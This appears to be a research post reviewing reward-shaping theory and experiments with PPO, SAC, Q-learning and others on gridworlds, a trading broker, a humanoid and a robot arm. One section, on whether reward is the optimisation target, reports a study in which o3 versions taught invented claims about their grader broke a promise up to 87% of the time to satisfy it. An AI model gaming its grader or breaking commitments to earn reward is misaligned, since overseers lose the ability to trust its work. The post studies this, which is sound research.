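δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = δ

PPO usually estimates advantages with generalised advantage estimation, which sums the current and later temporal-difference errors with shrinking weights, δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each error is the same as it would be without shaping, so the advantage estimates are the same too.

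At the start of training, though, the critic has not learned −Φ. If it predicts zero everywhere, shaping adds this to the advantage estimate:

−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …]

With λ = 0, shaping adds the one-step shaping reward to PPO's advantage estimate. With λ = 1, it adds only −Φ(sₜ), which doesn't favour any action. At the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights on later potentials add up to about 0.83, with about half of that on the next 11 steps. So early in training, PPO favours actions that lead to higher potentials.

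In the actor-critic version of Wiewiora's result, shaped PPO with a critic that starts at zero behaves like unshaped PPO with a critic that starts at Φ, provided the second critic is the same network with Φ added to its output. The initial guess Φ matters less as the critic learns from data.

In practice, several things can prevent the cancellation or make it inexact:

- The critic may learn slowly or fit the potential badly, especially if Φ jumps between neighbouring states.
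- Many implementations divide rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary. Shaping changes that estimate, so it also changes the size of the task reward, and the values the critic is trying to learn keep moving.
- Code may handle time limits inconsistently. If it keeps the last state's potential but sets the critic's value there to zero, the last error contains an extra γΦ(s′).
- The critic may not observe everything that determines Φ. If two corridor squares look identical but have potentials of −0.8 and −0.2, no critic that sees only the current view can subtract the right number in both.

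Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that an agent's limited view could make shaping either more or less useful. The potential supplies information the agent can't see, but it also makes the critic's target harder to learn.

### Does shaping cancel in PPO but not in SAC?

In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) chose SAC rather than PPO for their experiments. They argue that shaping doesn't affect learning in PPO because its multi-step returns cancel the intermediate shaping terms.

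Over n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave γⁿΦ(sₜ₊ₙ) − Φ(sₜ). But the final potential, γⁿΦ(sₜ₊ₙ), still depends on the agent's actions, and it disappears only if the critic has learned to subtract it. A critic that has learned this cancels a one-step shaping reward just as well. Longer returns weaken the effect of shaping on an untrained critic, but they remove it only when the return runs to the end of the episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that potential-based shaping changed how PPO learned, which wouldn't happen if the terms fully cancelled.

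The shaping term also cancels in SAC. Its policy moves towards probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where the temperature α sets the size of the entropy bonus. Once the critic has learned the shaped values, this expression becomes exp(−Φ(s)/α) × exp(Q(s, a)/α). The first factor is the same for all actions in a state, so it drops out when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. Shaping therefore affects SAC, as it does PPO, through the critic's errors during learning and the data the agent collects in the meantime. SAC usually learns from one-step targets, so the effect may well be larger or last longer than in PPO.

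Potential-based shaping can greatly reduce the return an agent reaches in practice. Juliani and colleagues trained SAC on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with some of its sensor readings removed. With one reading missing, the unshaped agent's best return averaged 3,321. Shaping with a potential from conservative Q-learning, a method for estimating values from recorded data, cut this to 1,038, and the agent did not recover within a million steps. A potential designed by the researchers gave 3,183, which was still below the unshaped agent in this case.

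### Reward scale and entropy in SAC

If a designer multiplies every reward by k, SAC's objective becomes

k × reward + α × entropy = k × [reward + (α/k) × entropy]

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant k doesn't change the optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it does in SAC. It has the same effect on SAC's optimal policy as keeping the original reward and dividing the temperature α by k. If α is 1 and there are two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the optimal policy takes the better one 73% of the time. If the Q-values differ by 5, it does so more than 99% of the time.

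A small sparse reward can make avoiding the goal optimal. Suppose a version of SAC chooses among four actions, with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. Choosing at random earns an entropy bonus of about 0.28 per step, so an agent that can wander forever collects a discounted total of about 28. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. Potential-based shaping shifts both totals equally, so it doesn't help, but raising the goal reward to 100 would.

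Other forms of dense reward can accidentally change the balance between the task reward and the entropy bonus. If a designer adds large progress bonuses and then scales the whole reward back to its old range, the task reward becomes smaller relative to the entropy bonus. Many versions of SAC adjust the entropy weight α during training to keep entropy near a target, which should offset a uniform change of scale but won't restore the balance between the task reward and the progress bonuses.

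### When shaping reduces the amount of data needed

Bahrpeyma notes that theorists have studied when shaping makes a task easier much less than when it preserves the optimum. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which shaping makes a task easier for one algorithm, UCBVI. UCBVI builds a model of the environment by counting how often each action leads to each state, then plans with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

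The designer supplies a rough value estimate, Ṽ, and a factor β such that the true optimal value is never more than βṼ. The UCBVI-Shaped algorithm scales the exploration bonus by Ṽ, so that the bonus is smaller where little reward is available, and caps the value of every state at βṼ.

The cap lets the agent ignore whole regions. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 0.8. The left-hand passage leads to a state with Ṽ = 0.3, and β is 1.5, so nothing on that side can be worth more than 0.45. After a few visits the agent stops going left, and it never has to explore states it can reach only that way. The closer the cap is to 0.8, the more visits the agent needs before it stops.

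The result is a bound on regret, the total return lost compared with the optimal policy over T episodes. For ordinary UCBVI, the main term grows with the square root of the number of states and with the square of the episode length H. For the shaped version, the main term includes only the states that can't be ruled out using the estimate, and β times the largest Ṽ replaces one factor of H. The remaining terms grow only logarithmically with T.

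In simulated mazes, the shaped algorithm had lower regret than the ordinary one. The benefit was largest in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and one side was useless, and it was smaller where all exploration led the same way. Capping the values usually helped more than scaling the bonus.

These results show that good advance knowledge can greatly reduce exploration, but they don't cover ordinary reward shaping, because UCBVI-Shaped never adds Ṽ to the reward. In the simulations, the researchers made Ṽ by distorting the true optimal values. The guarantee also requires the cap, βṼ, to be high enough. If it were below the true value along the best route, the agent might rule that route out.

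### How early data can decide the final policy

Even when shaping affects the value estimates only temporarily, it may have a permanent effect on the policy. Consider a policy-gradient learner that takes a left-hand route with probability 0.6, a right-hand route with probability 0.3, and fails otherwise. Both routes earn 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9. If the policy has one adjustable score per option, each score changes in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage:

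- left: 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06
- right: 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03
- failure: 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.09

If the policy starts out favouring the left-hand route two to one, training reinforces that route twice as much as the right, although it is no better, so the policy ends up favouring it by more than two to one. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls these "rich-get-richer" effects. Its example is an AI that could complete a coding task while feeling either happy or distressed, for the same reward. Training can exaggerate whichever tendency the AI started with.

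A potential that is higher on the left can initially bias the policy toward the left-hand route, because that route looks better until the critic learns to subtract the potential.

When the options aren't equally good, the same process can trap an agent in a local optimum. A reward based on straight-line distance to a goal may lead the agent into a dead end where every way out initially increases the distance. If its policy becomes nearly deterministic before it finds the way around, it stops collecting the data it needs to correct the mistake. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite experiments by Trott and colleagues in which agents got stuck like this, even though the distance reward preserved the global optimum.

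### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained with a shaped reward won't necessarily come to pursue the shaping terms, though people often describe trained agents as wanting their reward. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, reward makes the network more likely to take certain actions in certain situations, and the network need not represent the reward at all.

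Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. While the robot is learning, its decisions depend on things like rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those decisions. If it later discovers the button, it will never have acted in order to get the button pressed. Turner thinks it would probably not start doing so, and that a capable robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it could replace its interest in rubbish with an interest in the button.

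Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If the agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also favours agents that seek red objects. Convergence theorems don't settle whether agents learn to maximise reward, since they typically require the agent to keep trying every action, and a real robot that did so might destroy itself.

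Reward shaping fits Turner's view well, and in a footnote he calls it the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards express what a designer ultimately wants. Designers reward a robot arm for approaching a target because this helps it learn to reach the target. Whether the trained arm also lingers near the target depends on which behaviour those rewards strengthened.

Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradients, and many of the replies concern other systems. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a 2024 question on an online forum, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This does seem true of a planner that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one. Turner accepts it for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, but doubts that we can learn much about real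 systems from AIXI.

Another reply is that training on many different tasks may favour reward-seeking, because working out what earns reward helps with every task, while an interest in rubbish helps with only one. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, diverse enough training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Turner had anticipated that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward, but argued that it would strengthen the rewarded activities just as much.

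The strongest evidence against a broad reading of Turner's argument comes from language models, which have already learned the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work. One copy's documents made the opposite claim from the other's about what the grader rewards. They then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise.

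In a late version, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader's supposed preferences also generally rose during training.

Reinforcement learning can produce policies that depend on beliefs about reward. But Turner defines a "reward optimizer" more narrowly, as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. A model that breaks a promise to finish its task doesn't meet that definition. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

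## Experiments in tasks whose optimal policy is known

When an agent trained on a shaped reward does badly, either the reward made a bad policy optimal or the agent failed to find the optimal policy. In most tasks researchers can't tell which happened, because they can't compute the optimal policy. In the few tasks where they can compute it, they can check the reward and the learner separately.

### Testing a reward before training on it

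*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) reports such a check on a 7 × 7 grid divided into four rooms. The agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through the far corner, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and one move in ten goes in a direction the agent didn't choose. Because the grid has only 49 states, a computer can find the optimal policies under any reward exactly. The test takes a policy that is optimal under the new reward and measures how much of the original return an agent would lose by following it for one step and acting optimally afterwards. The score is the loss in the worst state, expressed as a negative number, so it is zero if the new reward preserves the task and below zero if it misleads the agent.

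One reward was the kind a designer might write by hand. At five states, including the four doorways, it gave 1 for an optimal action and −1 for any other, and it kept the reward at the goal. It scored −4.84. The likely cause is a loop like the one in the bicycle experiment. Going through a doorway, stepping back and going through again earns 1 every second step. If every move succeeds, this is worth about 10.3, compared with 10 for the goal.

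Devidze then trained a Q-learning agent on each reward, with 40 runs per reward, and measured its return under the original one.

| Reward | Invariance test | Episodes to reach 95% of the optimal return |
|---|---|---|
| Original, at the goal only | passes | 20,570 |
| Hand-written, at five states and the goal | fails | never |
| Potential-based, from the task's optimal values | passes | 15 |
| Potential-based, from the hand-written reward's optimal values | passes | 146 |
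| Optimised, at the same five states and the goal | passes | 14,252 |
| Optimised, at five states chosen by the method and the goal | passes | 822 |

With the hand-written reward, the agent reached a quarter of the optimal return after about 1,000 episodes and never reached three quarters. More training would not have helped, because the reward was wrong. But when Devidze computed the optimal values for the same reward and used them as a potential, the reward became safe and useful.

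The method that produces the optimised rewards searches for informative bonuses at a few states and requires every policy that is optimal under the new reward to be optimal for the task as well. This condition is weaker than the guarantee for potential-based shaping, because the new reward may make some of the task's optimal policies suboptimal.

Passing the test is a poor guide to learning speed, given the range from 15 to 20,570 episodes. The test also requires a task whose optimal policy is known, but when value iteration can find that policy, the same kind of test works on rewards written by experts. Devidze also warns that invariance may not hold when a neural network represents the states. In a second task, which required fetching a key before going to a goal, a policy-gradient agent with a neural network learned nothing from the original reward but learned well from four designed ones.

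### Exact solutions for benchmark tasks

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed exact solutions for much larger tasks. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 tasks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from the Procgen video games and 33 on MiniGrid gridworlds. For each task, a program began at the starting state and tried every action in every state it could reach, recording the reward and the next state each time. Some tasks had tens of millions of states.

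To make this feasible, the researchers used only deterministic tasks with a fixed start and 10 to 200 steps. In most of the Atari games, the agent acts only twice a second. They also rescaled large Atari rewards instead of clipping them to between −1 and 1, as is common, because clipping can change the optimal policy.

Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. At least one of them succeeded in 119, so DQN alone solved 24 and PPO alone solved 2, although the optimal policies were the same for both. A task counted as solved when the agent first achieved the optimal return. Training stopped at that point, so these figures don't show whether the agent would have kept the optimal policy if training had continued.

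The researchers looked for a property that would predict which tasks are hard. In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent can act optimally by choosing whichever action gives the highest average return when all later actions are random. PPO solved 80 of those 104, but only 15 of the other 51.

They generalised this with a simple algorithm called GORP. From the current state, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. It then moves on one step and repeats. With A possible actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience, which one can also write as

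T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It measures roughly how far ahead an algorithm must search before random play is a good enough guide.

Shaping could help by shortening the effective horizon. Suppose an agent chooses among four actions at each of ten steps, and only one sequence earns a reward. Random play finds that sequence about once in a million episodes, and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If shaping rewards each correct action immediately, the effective horizon stays short however long the episode is, even though the optimal policy is the same.

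Laidlaw and colleagues tested the account by training PPO and DQN on 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks. Their potentials were the negative distance to the goal, the number of open doors and the number of objects the agent had picked up. The change in effective horizon had a correlation of 0.48 with the change in the amount of data needed for PPO, and 0.35 for DQN. For an older measure, which ignores all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.70. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon does well for both algorithms. That seems too favorable for DQN, since the older measure's correlation was twice as high.

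Three other measures in the same comparison do not depend on the reward, so they predict that shaping changes nothing. Their median error, a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, must therefore also be the median factor by which shaping sped up or slowed down learning. The effective horizon's predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. They gave some indication of which tasks shaping would help most, but were less accurate about the size of the change than a prediction of no change.

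This experiment's analysis includes only tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so it could not have found a case where an agent converged to a bad policy only with shaping or only without it.

Shaping may also have changed the optimal policies of some tasks. The shaping term was Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without a discount, while the agents used γ = 0.99. Unless the code set the final potential to zero, an agent could permanently gain a point by opening a door it didn't need.

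### A broker that PPO could not learn to be

*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) examines a single failure in much more detail. Its PPO agent plays a broker in a simulated market. Clients' orders change the broker's inventory, and the broker trades in the open market to keep it under control. Trading fast is expensive, but trading slowly leaves the broker exposed to price movements. One client has a private signal about where the price is heading, while the others trade at random.

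Mathematicians had already solved this game. The best trading speed is a weighted sum of the broker's inventory, the informed client's inventory, the effect of past trades on the price, the private signal and the random orders, with weights that change over time. In the main experiments the agent could observe all of these quantities.

Wong and Campajola first ruled out errors in the set-up. The original solution assumes continuous trading, whereas the agent acts in 5,000 discrete steps per episode, so they also solved the discrete version. The two solutions differed by about 0.003 on a scale from −100 to 100. They also derived the reward from the broker's payoff and confirmed that the reward and the payoff agree on average.

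Each setting had five seeds and four million training steps, or about 800 episodes. The researchers saved the policy every 400,000 steps and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, because PPO can get worse late in training. The results therefore describe the best saved policy, which may not be the one PPO converged to.

Without random client orders, a standard feedforward network came fairly close to the solution, with a typical error of 5.5 in its trading speed. A recurrent network, which has a memory, was off by 16.3. With random orders, the errors rose to 20.4 for the feedforward network and 31.3 for the recurrent one. The optimal policy earned 0.13 in this setting, whereas the feedforward agent lost 7.1 and the recurrent agent lost 39.2. However, the agents also differed in their initial exploration noise, which was about 20 units for the feedforward agent without random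 orders and about 1 for the agents that faced them.

A network that is too small or has the wrong structure would fail under any reward. To check whether the networks could represent the optimal policy, the researchers trained the same networks by supervised learning on the correct action in each state. The feedforward network's error fell to 2.3, and was about 2.1 when the network controlled the broker. The recurrent network's error was 2.6 on states from the optimal policy, but between 12 and 340 when the network controlled the broker, presumably because small mistakes took it into states it had not been trained on.

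So the feedforward network could represent a good policy, but PPO did not find one as accurate. This check left out random orders, and PPO's worst failures occurred when they were included. Random orders add only one term to the weighted sum, though, so the network could probably represent that solution too.

The critic scored very well on the usual measure, explaining 93% of the variation in returns. To test whether it could also tell good actions from bad, Wong and Campajola compared two actions in each of 120 states, one 10 units above the agent's choice and one 10 units below. They simulated the rest of the episode 32 times for each action, using the same random numbers for both, and checked whether the critic gave the higher estimate to the action that earned more.

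It did so in 51.7% of cases, which is close to chance. Excluding cases where the simulations couldn't separate the two actions, the figure was 49.3%. The critic had learned which situations are good for a broker, but not which of two nearby actions is better. One action lasts for only a five-thousandth of the episode, so its effect is tiny compared with the differences between situations. This is a plausible but unproven reason for the failure, since PPO also uses the rewards from many later steps to judge an action.

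If the problem is that the effect of an action is hard to see, shaping should help. The experiment used the best possible potential, the exact optimal value function V\*, adding V\*(s′) − V\*(s) to each reward. The game has no discounting, a fixed starting state and a final potential of zero, so the conditions for policy invariance hold. On average, the shaped reward is then a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the agent's action and the best one.

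The experiment used five pairs of agents, with the same initial weights and market conditions within each pair. Shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three of the five pairs. The typical error in trading speed fell by 1.76, with an interval from −4.50 to 8.02. The payoff interval is so wide that shaping could have lowered the mean payoff or closed most of the gap to the optimum. The experiment does show that even a perfect potential did not reliably lead PPO to the optimal policy.

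In Devidze's gridworld, the same kind of potential let an agent learn in 15 episodes. That agent had a table with an entry for each of four actions in 49 states, so it could average out the noise in each entry. The broker chooses from a continuous range of speeds, and shaping made its rewards about 75% more variable from step to step. PPO's settings also spread the credit for an outcome over roughly the previous hundred actions, which would make the signal about any one action less clear.

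Multiplying every reward by 100 changed the learned policy, although it doesn't affect the optimal one. The mean payoff fell by 29.2 (interval 24.5 to 33.9), and the payoff fell for every seed. The share of variation that the critic explained dropped from 93% to 42%, so the larger targets probably made the critic harder to train. The scaling result is much stronger evidence than the shaping result for the claim that PPO can learn different policies from two rewards with the same optimum.

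Wong and Campajola also hid the informed client's inventory and signal. A controller that estimated them from the broker's own history earned 0.1297, almost the full optimum, while the PPO agents lost more than 20. PPO therefore failed to recover information that was available in that history. It did little better when the researchers halved the cost of trading and had it learn a correction to the old optimal policy. The correction closed only 2.2% of the gap to the new optimal policy.

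### The same rescaling in two algorithms

The effect of reward scale also depends on the algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained DDQN and PPO to adjust the population size of a genetic algorithm as it searches for a hidden string of n bits, a task with a known near-optimal policy. The reward was the improvement in the current guess minus the number of guesses evaluated, and in a second version they divided it by n. They trained separate agents for each n, so the division didn't change which policy was optimal.

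At n = 300, the near-optimal policy needs 5.75 evaluations per bit. Dividing the reward by n improved DDQN's best policy from 8.62 to 6.17, but PPO's only from 8.53 to 8.04. DDQN's good policies also became less common late in training. At n = 100 with the rescaled reward, 29% of the policies it produced throughout training performed about as well as a strong policy derived from theory, but only 9% of those from the last quarter did.

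Part of this may be due to a difference in objectives rather than to the learner. A known solution is a fair standard only if the agent is optimising the same objective, but the near-optimal policy minimises the undiscounted number of evaluations, whereas the agents discounted future rewards with γ = 0.99. Removing the discount later helped DDQN.

### Why solved tasks are unusual

Tasks with known solutions are either small or have a convenient structure. Devidze's main grid has 49 states, the BRIDGE tasks are short and have no randomness, and the broker's game has a solution only because its dynamics are linear and its payoff is quadratic. Such tasks can leave out features that matter in other tasks. In a 30-step version of Pong, the effective horizon implied that learning would take about 5 billion steps, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues think the agents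 learned to hit the ball once and reused the skill, which their effective horizon measure can't capture.

One way to get more varied tasks is to choose a value function and a policy first, then construct an environment in which they are optimal. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, and trained five algorithms on the resulting simulated arms and vehicles. TD3 came closest to the optimum when the arm started in random positions, but PPO came closest by a large margin when the arm always started in the same position. PPO also did best on a vehicle with delayed controls.

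These experiments show that it is risky to generalise from one algorithm, although they didn't compare rewards. Wong and Campajola tested shaping only with PPO and the feedforward network, so we can't tell from their result whether TD3 or SAC would have found the broker's optimal policy with the same potential.

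## Experiments that keep the algorithm and change the reward

When a task has no known solution, researchers can still train the same algorithm with different rewards, keep everything else fixed, and score all the policies on the same task metric. Any difference larger than the usual variation between runs is then due to the reward, at least for that algorithm.

### Two potentials in a small grid

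Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran such an experiment with 160 PPO runs, ten for each combination of reward, task and field of view. Before training, they pre-registered the conditions, measures and statistical tests for the main comparisons. The agent has to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the other. A wall blocks the way in one task and a line of lava in the other, each with a single opening, and the map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area, depending on the run. Under the sparse reward, it receives between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, with a higher reward for arriving sooner.

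Two of the shaped rewards are potential-based, one using the straight-line distance to the goal and the other using the length of the shortest open path. Both meet the conditions for policy invariance, apart from a small error at the time limit.

The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is the average success rate over training. On the lava task, the shortest-path potential raised this average by 0.27 compared with the sparse reward when the agent had the wide view (95% interval 0.09 to 0.48), and by 0.35 with the narrow view (0.18 to 0.54). It beat the straight-line potential by similar amounts. The straight-line potential was no better than the sparse reward on the lava task, and it lowered the average by 0.12 on the wall task with the narrow view.

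This measure mixes learning speed with final success. An agent that fails for the first half of training and then succeeds 90% of the time gets the same 0.45 as one that succeeds 45% of the time throughout. To separate the two, each cell below gives the average success rate during training, the success rate at the end of training, and the number of runs out of ten that never learned.

| Task and view | Sparse reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
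|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 / 0.76 / 1 | 0.45 / 0.61 / 3 | 0.84 / 0.93 / 0 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 / 0.71 / 2 | 0.45 / 0.71 / 1 | 0.79 / 0.89 / 0 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 / 1.00 / 0 | 0.90 / 0.97 / 0 | 0.88 / 0.98 / 0 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 / 0.96 / 0 | 0.82 / 0.93 / 0 | 0.65 / 0.68 / 3 |

On the wall task with the narrow view, the straight-line potential mostly slowed learning. It lowered average success by 0.12 but final success by only 0.03.

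On the lava task with the narrow view, the shortest-path potential raised final success from 0.71 to 0.89. But two of the ten sparse runs never learned, and the other eight must have averaged between about 0.86 and 0.89. The potential therefore prevented complete failures without making successful agents much better. With the wide view, there was some difference among successful agents too, since the nine sparse runs that learned averaged about 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the shaped runs. Training stopped after three million steps, and the slower runs might have caught up if it had continued.

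The final score also depends on whether the agent samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. In five of the sparse-reward runs on the lava task with the wide view, the agent ran out of time in 22% of episodes when it sampled and in 38% when it took the most probable action. That gap is almost as large as the one between the sparse reward and the better potential.

The sparse agents mainly struggled to find the gap in the lava. In 88% of their timeouts, the agent never crossed the lava line. Straight-line distance ignores obstacles, whereas the shortest path leads through the gap. But a designer needs the full map to compute the shortest path, so a potential based on it also gives the agent information it can't observe. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of that information from the benefit of shaping.

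### Deaths, loops and failed runs

Early in training, both potentials made the agent more likely to die. In the first 500,000 steps with the wide view, 23% of episodes ended in lava with the sparse reward, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line potential. With the narrow view, the figures were 19%, 43% and 58%.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted this, because final states have zero potential and so a step into lava earns a positive shaping reward. They also tried lowering the potential of squares next to lava to keep the agent away, but 56% of early episodes still ended in lava. The lower potential reduces the reward for approaching the lava, but it also increases the reward for the last step into it.

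These deaths are more informative about learning than about the final policy. The sparse agents died in 61% of episodes during their first 50,000 steps, but in less than 2% at the end of training. Early deaths matter little in simulation, but on a real robot they could be a reason to reject a reward even if it eventually led to a good policy.

The naive bonus rewards steps closer to the goal but doesn't penalise steps away. In the 20 failed runs with this bonus, the agents looped in nearly every test episode. They collected about 11 in bonuses before time ran out, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 under the potential-based version of the same distance. Early in training, they also died less often than any other group, in 8% of episodes on the lava task, presumably because a dead agent can't collect more bonuses. Longer training would probably not have helped, because this reward can make looping optimal.

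The three failures with the shortest-path potential on the wall task are harder to explain. In those runs the agent also looped, and almost every training episode ran out of time. Yet the other seven runs reached final success rates of 0.94 to 1.00, about as good as the sparse agents, and potential-based shaping doesn't make looping optimal.

One possible cause of the failures was the small reward that a negative potential gives for every step spent away from the goal. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected an undiscounted total reward of 2.5 to 2.8, compared with 2.1 for episodes that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential of every non-final state, which turned the small reward into a small penalty, but two of ten new runs still never learned. They suggest that the critic may have been unable to learn the shaped values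 from such a narrow view, or that the code's automatic rescaling of rewards may have interfered, but they tested neither idea.

Three failures out of ten, compared with none for the sparse reward, could be chance, and the pre-registered test found no significant difference. But the five failures across both versions of the potential suggest that shaping may sometimes trap PPO. I think this is likely enough that I would not call shaping safe just because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

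### The same score with a different gait

Potential-based shaping barely changed a simulated humanoid's score but did change how it ran. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, used PPO to train the robot to follow speed and turning commands. Their baseline rewarded following the commands and penalised things like jerky movement, high torque and losing balance. They then added three terms, which favoured an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs.

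In the direct version, these terms reward the robot at every step for having a good posture. The potential-based version uses the same terms as potentials, so the robot gains nothing by holding the same posture.

The researchers trained ten runs with the baseline reward alone, ten with the direct terms and ten with the potential-based terms, and scored all of them on the baseline reward. The three groups ended with similar scores. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher than the baseline group, while the direct group scored slightly lower. The potential-based runs were also more consistent, with a variance of 0.95 between runs, compared with 1.9 for the direct terms and 2.0 for the baseline.

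The robots moved differently, though. Those trained on the baseline reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues think this stance gave them sideways stability early in training, when they still often lost their balance. The robots kept the stance even though it made fast turns harder, and their episodes often ended early during such turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected the stance.

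Robots with the direct terms ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.6-metre target, while robots with the potential-based terms ran at 0.639 metres. This fits the theory, because the direct term keeps rewarding the target height, whereas the potential-based term can only guide the robot while it learns.

However, the guarantee did not hold exactly for the potential-based terms. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable when they discounted the potentials, so they set the shaping discount to 1, while PPO kept a discount of 0.99. This mismatch adds 0.01 times the potential to the reward at every step, in effect a very weak direct term. Going by the published weights, which were 5 for the torso, 2 for height and 1 for the legs in the direct version, the leftover terms were 100 to 500 times weaker than the direct ones. They probably had little effect on which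 gait was optimal. If so, the inward stance was a local optimum of the baseline reward, and shaping helped PPO avoid it.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker than the evidence on scores, because the researchers judged the gaits by eye and reported the average heights without saying how much the heights varied between runs.

They also varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its normal value. The baseline score changed much less with the potential-based terms than with the direct ones. Multiplying a potential by ten gives another potential, so in theory the optimal policy stays the same. Multiplying a direct term by ten, however, makes posture more important relative to the task. A large reward for an upright torso hurt performance most, because a running robot's torso naturally leans and sways.

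### Scoring policies on each other's rewards

Many dense rewards in robotics come with no guarantee. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared one such reward with two sparse alternatives. The task was to move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm to a target and keep it there.

- The guiding reward is 1 for each step inside the target, and minus the distance to the target otherwise. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.
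- The contact reward is 1 for each step inside the target and 0 otherwise. Each episode again lasts 1,000 steps.
- The minimum-time reward is −1 per step until the tip is inside the target and almost still, which ends the episode. If time runs out first, the arm moves to a new starting position but the target stays where it is.

The researchers trained SAC 30 times on each formulation with the same hyperparameters. Agents learned quickly with the guiding reward and nearly as quickly with the contact reward. They learned more slowly with the minimum-time reward, and the runs varied more.

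The final policies ranked differently. In tests of 5,000 steps per episode, minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast as the others when the target was large, and about twice as fast when it was small. They also stayed inside it longer. Because the episodes were so long, a few in which an arm never reached the target could account for much of the difference in average arrival time.

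Vasan and colleagues also scored each policy on the rewards that the other policies had trained on. This can help show whether a bad result comes from the reward or from the learner. Suppose policy A trained on reward A and policy B on reward B. If B scores higher than A on reward A, the learner did not find an optimal policy for reward A. If each policy scores higher on its own reward, the two rewards may favour different behaviour. A fair comparison requires the same starting states and episode lengths for both policies, and a score that matches the learner's objective. SAC, for example, also maximises entropy, which the task score leaves out.

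With the small target, the minimum-time policies scored higher on the guiding reward than the policies trained on it. The guiding reward therefore doesn't fully explain the slow arm movements. A policy that reached the target sooner would have earned more guiding reward, but SAC didn't find one when training on that reward.

With the large target, the two groups scored about the same on the guiding reward, even though the minimum-time policies arrived sooner. The scores can be this close because an arm earns most of its reward after it arrives. In a 1,000-step episode, an arm that takes 20 steps to arrive spends 980 steps inside the target, and one that takes 60 spends 940, so their scores differ by only a few per cent.

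The policies trained with the other two formulations did badly on the minimum-time reward, largely because they rarely slowed almost to a stop in the target. Neither of their rewards required this, so the result mostly reflects a difference between the tasks.

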